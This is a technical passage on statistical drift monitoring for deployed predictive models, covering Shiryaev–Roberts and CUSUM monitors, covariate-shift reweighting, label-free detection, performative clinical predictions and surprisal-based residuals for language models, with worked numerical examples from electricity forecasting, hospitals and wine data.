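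In simulations with constant quality, Heinrichs's rule raised false alarms in under 5% of runs, while repeated, uncorrected t-tests did so in about 80%. The rule also worked when quality fell suddenly, although a sudden drop violates the smoothness condition.

Another experiment shows that the rule also responds to improvements. The share of one class in the data rose from 50% to 90%. A neural network with fixed weights kept its accuracy of about 95%, but the expected accuracy of one that kept retraining rose to about 97.4%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, this improvement is a relevant deviation. Heinrichs considers such alarms useful, since an unexplained improvement also deserves investigation.

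In the seasonal example, the tolerance would have to be 0.8. If a factory then added 1 to the mean, the mean would still be within the tolerance for 42% of the cycle. A tolerance this wide prevents seasonal alarms, but it also hides harmful changes while the season offsets them.

Other methods apply the tolerance to the model's expected loss. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average loss since deployment, so a long period of low loss can hide a recent increase. Suppose a hospital tolerates an average misdiagnosis rate of 15%, and its model misdiagnoses 10% of the first 10,000 patients and 20% of later patients. The average passes 15% only after another 10,000 patients.

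*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses bets to test whether the loss exceeds a limit, without assuming how the data will shift. The earlier bet on misdiagnoses does the same in the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion. With a limit of 15%, the bound on false alarms holds however the mix of patients varies, as long as the chance of a misdiagnosis given the past stays below 15%. Old correct diagnoses have little effect on the sum, because it includes bets started at every recent point.

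*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) gives a test for whether the decision based on the model has become worse than an alternative by more than a tolerance. For a fixed schedule of checks, the test limits the chance of any false alarm. With enough data, it detects a sufficiently harmful change within about one data window plus the gap between checks. The criterion reflects that a supplier has no reason to act on a small forecast error if it would buy the same amount of power anyway.

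### Reweighting the baseline

Conformal test martingales are computed from the ranks of new scores among old ones, so they also raise alarms when the inputs change harmlessly. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving more weight to the baseline cases that resemble current inputs.

For example, suppose the score is the absolute residual and the supplier has a baseline of 100 scores, 10 from hot hours and 90 from mild ones, but hot hours now make up half of the stream. A new score from a hot hour is smaller than four of the hot scores and larger than all the others. Without weighting, its p-value, the share of scores above it with a random correction for ties, lies between 0.04 and 0.05, which looks unusual. WATCH weights each baseline score by how common its inputs are now relative to the baseline, which is 5 for hot hours and 0.56 for mild ones. This raises the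 p-value to between 0.19 and 0.24.

These weights are unknown in practice, so WATCH estimates them with a classifier trained to distinguish baseline inputs from recent ones. WATCH starts with equal weights and begins reweighting when a second martingale, run on the inputs alone, passes a threshold. If the main monitor later raises an alarm, evidence of changed inputs from the second martingale suggests a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. Without that evidence, the alarm suggests a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

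The Shiryaev–Roberts version keeps its bound on the average run length if the weighted p-values are independent and uniform. This requires that the weights be correct and that each observation depend on the earlier ones only as a set, not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added the second condition in a later version of the paper, after finding a counterexample in which a supposedly fair bet gains 8.3% on average. Independent observations satisfy that condition, but autocorrelated residuals generally do not.

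The version Prinster and colleagues tested also stops adding new cases to the baseline once reweighting begins. All later p-values then depend on the same sample, so the theorem applies directly only to the first reweighted observation. They suggest drawing a new baseline sample for each observation, or assuming that the existing one is large enough to match the true distribution of scores. Weighting makes that assumption harder to meet, because the 100 weighted scores in the example carry only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

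WATCH was tested on data about US medical spending (the MEPS survey), bicycle rentals and superconducting materials, and on images. In one MEPS test, the inputs shifted after 500 observations without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. On average over 200 runs, the unweighted monitor raised an unnecessary alarm and WATCH did not. On photographs with artificially altered brightness, WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe level, while the unweighted monitor raised one even at the mild level.

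They compared detection delays for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, at a target average run length of 20,000. The table's last column is for Podkopaev and Ramdas's 2021 method, which tracks how often prediction intervals miss the outcome.

| Data | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts | Unweighted Shiryaev–Roberts | Tracking interval misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 102 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 156 | 157 | 154 |
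| Superconductors | 143 | 142 | 193 |

The weights barely slowed detection in these tests. Prinster and colleagues describe the Shiryaev–Roberts versions as significantly faster than tracking misses, but for bicycle rentals the difference is within the margin of error. A weighted martingale with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm took 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the change. The change came only 100 observations after deployment, so this martingale had lost little of its capital by then. If the change had come later, Shiryaev–Roberts would probably have had a larger advantage.

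WATCH's alarm shows that reweighting has failed, which does not always mean that users are harmed. In one simulation, the classifier was too simple to estimate the weights, and WATCH raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals had become more reliable than required. Predictions can also become less useful without an alarm, because WATCH can keep its intervals reliable by widening them when inputs move to a region where the model has always been inaccurate.

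### Replacing the baseline as time passes

A simpler remedy is to keep refitting the baseline to recent data. Suppose the supplier subtracts the average of the last 100 residuals from each new one. This average lags by about 50 observations, and the seasonal mean changes by at most 0.005 per observation, so the apparent shift never exceeds about 0.25. This is safely below half the design shift, so the seasonal climb in log Λ disappears.

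But the same subtraction also hides a real decline that happens at the same rate. If the model's error grows by 0.005 standard deviations per observation, it reaches 5 standard deviations after 1,000 observations, while the apparent shift stays at 0.25 standard deviations.

A rolling baseline also absorbs sudden changes. After a lasting shift of 1, the average of the last w residuals reaches the new level within w observations, and the logarithm of the statistic rises by at most about w/8 on average before it starts to fall. With a window of 50, that rise is about 6, which is usually too little to reach an alarm level of 8.6. By this rough calculation, which ignores the random error in the rolling average, the window must be longer than about 70 to detect the shift and shorter than about 200 to remove the seasonal pattern. For a shift of 0.5, the window would have to be longer than about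 280 and shorter than 100, so no window meets both conditions.

Restarting the monitor regularly with a new baseline has the same weakness, because the latest level of error becomes the new normal at each restart. A second monitor that keeps the original baseline can reveal slow decline, but it needs one of the other remedies to handle seasonal variation.

### When harmless and harmful changes look alike

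Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, study a stream that can undergo a harmless change, a harmful one or both, at unknown times. Their example is vibration readings from a motor bearing, which change when the load changes and also when the bearing fails. The operator knows the distribution of the readings with neither change, with each change alone and with both. Their statistic divides the likelihood of the data under a harmful change by their likelihood under the best harmless explanation. With a threshold of A, the average run length is at least A/2, and the worst-case delay is at most about (log A)/I, where I is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution with the harmful change to one without it.

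Suppose a hot season harmlessly raises the supplier's mean residual to 0.8, and a factory raises it to 1. Then I is 0.2²/2, or 0.02. For an average run length of 10,000, the delay limit is about 500 observations, compared with 20 if the only normal mean were zero. Ram and Ramdas's lower bound implies that other rules cannot do much better. The delay grows as the harmless distribution gets closer to the harmful one, and if the two are identical, the change cannot be detected.

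The argument for this has three premises.

1. Whether an alarm comes by hour n depends only on what the monitor has recorded by then, and perhaps on some independent random numbers.

2. A harmless change H and a harmful change D give the whole record the same probability distribution.

3. The operator wants a quick alarm after D and few alarms after H.

From the first two premises, the alarm time T has the same distribution in both cases:

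P_H(T ≤ n) = P_D(T ≤ n) for every n.

If a rule has a 90% chance of raising an alarm within 100 hours of the factory's opening, it has the same chance within 100 hours of an equivalent harmless change. The third premise therefore cannot be satisfied, even with a larger baseline sample or a better statistic.

The second premise is strong because it covers the timing of the change as well as its final size. A factory raises demand at once, whereas humidity builds up gradually, but this difference helps distinguish them only if it lasts. When a jump of 1 is compared with a steady ten-hour climb to the same level, the total evidence for the jump over the climb averages only 1.9 on the log scale, far below 8.6. For a 100-hour climb it averages about 17, which is usually enough.

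The operator can avoid the third premise by defining harm by the residuals. If a forecast error of 20 megawatts costs the same whether humidity or a factory causes it, the supplier should want an alarm in both cases. The conflict arises only when the cause matters, for example when the humidity will pass by itself but the factory requires a new model.

In that case, the supplier has to change the first premise by recording more, such as humidity or the residuals from a neighbouring city that has the same weather but not the factory. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran separate monitors on the inputs and outputs of a system that steers an aircraft along a runway. They expected a worn camera to change the images but not the distribution of the aircraft's deviations from the centreline, and a new airport to change both. In 100 simulated trials,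 the monitors identified the worn camera after 15 observations on average and the new airport after 22, with no false alarms. The monitors could distinguish these problems because the designers knew which signals each would affect, but they could not distinguish two problems that changed the same signals in the same way.

A hospital may lack checked diagnoses to compare with a medical model's predictions. Dolin and colleagues propose first testing for changes in the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them, then testing for a loss of performance only if one of these tests finds a change. This avoids treating every shift as harmful. However, if the first tests miss a change, the hospital never tests whether that change has made the model's diagnoses worse.

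## What a change in residuals says about leaving the training distribution

If an electricity supplier's monitor raises a genuine alarm, the distribution of the model's residuals has changed. The supplier can't conclude from the alarm alone that its forecasts have got worse or that the model is receiving inputs unlike those in its training data. Either can happen without an alarm, and an alarm can occur when neither has happened.

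### What an alarm can establish

| Situation | Do the residuals change distribution? | Do the predictions get worse? | Do the inputs change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hot summer that the model handles well | No | No | Yes |
| A factory opens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk rises for men and falls for women | No | Only within each sex | No |
| Meters start to read 2% too high | Yes | No | No |
| A hospital uses a model trained elsewhere | No | No | No, but they never matched the training data |

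The factory leaves every input familiar but still takes the model outside its training distribution, because the same inputs now go with higher demand.

Errors of opposite sign cancel in the third row. Suppose a hospital's model gives every patient on a ward a 30% risk of a complication, which is correct at first for both men and women. The risk then rises to 40% for men and falls to 20% for women, and each new patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman. The residual, outcome minus predicted probability, is still 0.7 for 30% of patients and −0.3 for the rest. Its distribution and the average squared error are therefore unchanged, although the prediction is now wrong for everyone. Separate monitors for men and women would detect the change.

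At a demand of 1,000 megawatts, the faulty meters add 20 megawatts to every residual, just as the factory does, but the forecasts of true demand are as accurate as before. The supplier needs something other than its residuals, such as a reference meter, to tell whether the meters or the factory caused the change.

As the last row shows, if the hospital records its baseline sample on its own patients, even a very poor fit between the model and those patients will not by itself trigger an alarm.

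Input changes are also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 98.2% to 84.4% for a second, although both received the same new photographs.

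An operator can learn more by monitoring the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes separately, because detectors that use only the errors treat every alarm as a changed relation. *What Changed?* (2026) tested separate monitoring on simulated streams of 20,000 observations in which the relation changed, the inputs changed or nothing changed. The monitor that tracked both was the only detector that raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type of change correctly every time, though it was slower than the others.

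Changes in how outcomes are recorded matter especially when a language model does the recording. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies systems in which a second language model, the judge, scores the answers. If the scores fall, either model may have changed, so the paper proposes testing the judge separately on a stream of anchor observations. Repeating the usual test at every observation, at an uncorrected 5% level, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A betting-based test stayed within its false-alarm limit and needed no calibration data.

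### White wine, then red

The choice of score determines which of these conclusions an alarm supports. In an early demonstration, Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality ratings of 1,000 white wines. They ran their rank-based Shiryaev–Roberts monitor on 1,000 more white wines, as calibration data, followed by 1,000 red ones. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random selections. The delay is the number of red wines up to the alarm.

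| Score | Median delay | Middle half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed residual, neural network | 51 | 42 to 67 |
| Absolute residual, neural network | 81 | 58 to 130 |
| Signed residual, support vector regression | 142 | 94 to 270 |
| Absolute residual, support vector regression | 562 | 272 to no alarm |
| Distance to the nearest training input | 27 | 25 to 29 |

The distance score was the fastest, but it does not use the ratings, so it would give the same alarm for a model that predicted red wines perfectly. The absolute residual is closest to what an operator means by performance, but it was the slowest. With support vector regression, it raised no alarm in at least a quarter of the runs. The signed residual is faster because it also uses the direction of the errors, so it can detect a consistent bias before the errors become noticeably larger.

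Residual scores did respond to some extent to a loss of accuracy. Of the four kinds of model in the experiment, the neural network lost the most accuracy on red wine, and its signed residuals gave the shortest detection delay among the residual scores. Vovk and colleagues also point out that these scores will not detect a moderate change in the inputs if the model is robust to it, which is reasonable because the model does not need retraining.

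The experiment is less useful for comparing procedures. On the neural network's signed residuals, CUSUM had a median delay of 55 observations with a threshold of 10,000, and Shiryaev–Roberts had a median delay of 51 with a threshold of one million. These thresholds probably don't give the same false-alarm rate. In a separate simulation without a change, CUSUM reached 400,000 within a million observations in 0.82% of runs. If its false-alarm rate is inversely proportional to the threshold, its average run length at 10,000 is about 3 million observations, compared with 1.1 million for Shiryaev–Roberts, which would then raise false alarms nearly three times as often. One observation can multiply either statistic by at most about 1.5, so correcting for this difference would reduce Shiryaev–Roberts's four-observation lead by at least two or three observations.

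Vovk and colleagues also shuffled the wines within each group and switched from white to red all at once. The experiment therefore did not test correlated residuals or gradual drift.

### Outcomes that come late or not at all

The wine monitor received each rating immediately. When outcomes arrive later, the lag adds directly to the detection delay. For a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, that lag is a month.

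If the supplier learns only a random tenth of the outcomes, residuals arrive a tenth as often. The supplier can lower the threshold, because an average run length of 1,000 residuals now lasts 10,000 hours. Detecting a shift of 1 standard deviation then takes about 9.6 residuals, or 96 hours, instead of 14 hours.

Uneven delays in learning outcomes can cause false alarms. A hospital knows about a readmission on the day it happens, but it must wait until 30 days after discharge to be sure that a patient has not returned. If it enters outcomes as they arrive, the first month's data will consist entirely of readmissions, and the monitor will falsely indicate that the model underestimates the risk. The hospital should enter every patient's outcome 30 days after discharge.

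The model can also influence which outcomes the hospital learns. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a long-known problem called verification bias, in which a test result affects whether a patient gets a definitive examination. For example, if only patients with a positive prediction get a biopsy, the hospital never finds out about the cancers that the model missed, so their number could double without changing the recorded residuals.

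### Replacing true errors with estimates

When outcomes are missing, an operator can monitor an estimate of the error instead. However, a monitor that uses only inputs and predictions cannot detect some changes. When the factory opens, the temperatures and times of day are the same as before, so the forecasts are too, and no rule based on these data can detect the change. Methods without outcomes therefore need an assumption about how errors relate to inputs.

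Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off above which the second model flags a case as a probable large error. After release, they monitor the share of flagged cases, using the inequality

share with large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged wrongly.

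Suppose that 20% of cases in the labelled data have large errors, and the second model flags 18% of all cases, including 3% that it flags wrongly. If the flagged share later rises to 30% and the wrongly flagged share is still at most 3% of all cases, then at least 27% of cases now have large errors, an increase of at least 7 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when this minimum increase exceeds a tolerance plus a margin for random error.

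The guarantee is that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. It rests on the assumption that the average rate of wrong flags since release is no higher than the rate in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in only about half of their test cases, although in the others the rate was often less than one percentage point higher.

They also tested a more sensitive version, which compares the 27% with the 15% that the second model flagged correctly in the labelled data. On more than 7,000 artificial shifts, it detected 83% of the shifts that were harmful according to the same test run on true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with natural differences between states and years, the more sensitive test detected only 48%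 of harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false.

Another approach uses disagreement between models. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) give a classifier a final layer with random weights. They draw many alternative sets of predictions from this layer and record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the main model. Their method, D3M, raises an alarm when this share exceeds nearly all the values computed on held-out normal data. The idea is that the alternatives diverge only where the training data do not determine the answer.

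If the deployment data follow the training distribution, a check at a 10% level has about a 10% chance of a false alarm. That rate applies to a single check, not to the life of the monitor. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones, under further assumptions about the shift and the true labels. With 50 cases per check, D3M detected 99% of shifts in images of lymph nodes from different hospitals and 69% in heart-disease data, where the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points.

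The D3M experiments also include a real case in which the inputs changed without much harm. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that mixed in patients of other ages, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

A few true outcomes make a much stronger guarantee possible. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses another model to guess the missing outcomes and corrects the resulting bias with cases whose outcomes are known:

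estimated loss = (true loss on labelled cases) + η × (guessed loss on unlabelled cases − guessed loss on labelled cases).

Each term in brackets is an average. The two averages of guessed losses have the same expected value, so the estimate is correct on average however bad the guesses are. Better guesses reduce only its random error. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, the best η multiplies the variance by 1 − 0.94ρ², where ρ is the correlation between true and guessed losses. At ρ = 0.7, the variance falls by almost half.

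The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and this limit requires no assumption about the guesses or the kind of shift. However, the method needs new labelled cases at every step, drawn from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the average loss passed its limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 when it used only the labelled cases. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the test.

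The same estimate could go into a Shiryaev–Roberts monitor, because a bet needs only the correct average given the past. However, the estimated loss can be as low as −η, so the bet would have to be small, which offsets some of the benefit of the estimate's lower variance. With η = 1 and a permitted error rate of 15%, the factor 1 + λ(estimate/0.15 − 1) stays non-negative only if λ is at most 0.13. With one true outcome at a time, the best bet against a doubling of the error rate has λ = 0.18.

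### When predictions change the outcomes

In medicine, complete and timely outcomes can still mislead, because clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 40% risk of sepsis without extra treatment. Clinicians give antibiotics to half of them, which halves those patients' risk, so only 30% of the group develop sepsis. The residuals now average −0.1 although the model is right. If clinicians come to trust the model and treat everyone, the average falls to −0.2. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* cites an argument that an effective model should change the world in this way, so a shift in the data can be a sign of success.

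Monitoring only untreated patients avoids the effect of treatment but creates a selection problem, because most of them have low predicted risks. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, prove that under either of two conditions this approach can still work if the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk instead of tracking an overall error rate.

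One condition is that, among patients with the same prediction, treatment decisions are unrelated to what would happen without treatment. A Shiryaev–Roberts score that averages 1 at every predicted risk then also averages 1 among untreated patients, and the bound on false alarms still holds. Clinicians would violate this condition if they first treated patients in whom they noticed signs of illness that the model did not use.

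The alternative condition allows such selection if its effect stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% might have a true risk of 30%, because clinicians treat the sickest. If this 10-point gap never changes, a rise from 30% to 35% among the untreated means a rise from 40% to 45% in the whole group. Clinicians' growing trust in the model can change the gap, and nobody can check directly whether it has changed, because the treated patients' outcomes without treatment are unknown.

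Clinicians' trust in the model also slows detection. Feng and colleagues simulated a change that was largest among patients with the highest predicted risk. As clinicians followed the model more often, fewer of these patients went untreated and the alarm took longer. At the highest level of trust, a monitor that reweighted the untreated patients to represent everyone detected nothing, even though it used the exact treatment probabilities.

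They then applied their form of CUSUM to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using the first 200 patients as the baseline. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these was responsible. When they retrained the model continually and began monitoring in October 2020, they found no decline in its performance.

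Feng and colleagues simulated several monitors for a readmission model, including one that ignored the effect of treatment. That monitor was the fastest when the change affected every patient, partly because follow-up appointments had already lowered the apparent accuracy of high-risk predictions. In other settings it was among the slowest. Assigning follow-up partly at random removes the bias from treatment, but it slowed detection when a change affected only patients without follow-up, because it left fewer such patients to observe.

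### Residuals for classifiers and language models

The clinical examples use the outcome minus the predicted probability as the residual, which works for any yes-or-no prediction. With more than two classes, one can use the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Surprisal is naturally higher when the model is unsure, so one subtracts the value that the model itself expects, which is the entropy of its prediction:

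residual = −log p(outcome) − Σ p(y) × (−log p(y)).

Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If the first class occurs, the surprisal is 1 bit and the residual is −0.5. If either of the others occurs, the residual is 0.5. When the probabilities are correct, the residual averages zero.

A language model is a classifier of this kind, since it predicts a distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Each token in the text it receives, such as a customer email, gives a residual. *When Less is More* (2026) provides some evidence that subtracting the entropy is a suitable correction. It sorted the tokens in each text by entropy and found that, in human-written text, surprisal rose by 0.97 for each unit rise in entropy, close to the ideal of 1. This shows that the correction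 works across easy and hard passages, but the residuals may still average more than zero, or stay high throughout a document on an unfamiliar subject. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the relevant change in such streams is usually a change in the conditional distribution given the past.

The residual can also fail to show that text is completely unlike the training data. If random digits replace the emails and the model gives each digit a probability of 1/10, surprisal and entropy are both 3.3 bits per digit. The residual is therefore zero, because the model's uncertainty is appropriate for the new inputs.

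On text that the model generated, this residual contains no information about the text's quality. The model draws each token from its own predicted distribution, so, as *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) notes, the expected surprisal equals the entropy. The residual therefore averages zero given the past, whether the statements are true or false. A Shiryaev–Roberts monitor based on the probability transform would keep its false-alarm guarantee but could detect only a fault in the software that draws the tokens. If that software favours likely tokens, as many systems do, residuals computed from the original probabilities average below zero because of that setting, whatever the quality of the text.

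For example, *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that the entropy per word of text generated by two language models increased with the text's length, whereas it would stay constant in a perfectly calibrated model. Surprisal rises along with the entropy, so the residual does not reveal this defect. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) instead measures the gap between the entropy of the model's output and the model's average surprisal on real text, which requires outside data.

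A useful residual for generated text likewise needs an outcome from outside the model, such as whether generated code passes its tests or how clinicians edit an AI scribe's notes. Even then, existing methods may not suit the data. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier e-detectors required data with a particular structure, and none could monitor a single stream of free text.

### How close the published tests come to a deployed system

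Kraevskiy and Prokhorov (2026), in *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE*, apply the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic to the internal variables of a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. They run this process backwards to turn each observation into a list of numbers. If the observation follows the pre-change law, the numbers should be independent and standard normal, much as the probability transform turns outcomes into uniform numbers. They measure how far the numbers in a recent window depart from that distribution and compute the statistic from the result.

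They set the threshold for at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the monitoring period. On three kinds of simulated data, false alarms occurred in 1.8% to 2.9% of 1,000 runs. On images of handwritten digits, they occurred in 18.7% of runs, and a more accurate way of reversing the process only reduced this to 16.5%. The variance of the transformed images was 0.845 instead of 1 because the diffusion model had not learned the normal data well enough. A variance below 1 would make false alarms rarer in the supplier's monitor, but this monitor responds to a departure in any direction.

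No published study appears to have tested the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure on the residuals of a large deployed system when autocorrelation, an estimated baseline and drifting inputs were all present. Kraevskiy and Prokhorov used a standard research dataset of images, and Vovk and colleagues shuffled their wine data. Zhou and colleagues used notes from a real AI scribe but assembled their streams by random sampling. The nausea study kept real patients in chronological order and estimated its baseline, but it used a form of CUSUM on 2,434 patients at one hospital.

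Tests of other detectors on conversations with language models suggest that the combination is difficult. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and in one experiment the best detector found only 6.7% of the changes. In another experiment, answer quality declined from the first turn even in conversations meant to represent normal operation, so there was no stable period from which to take a baseline.
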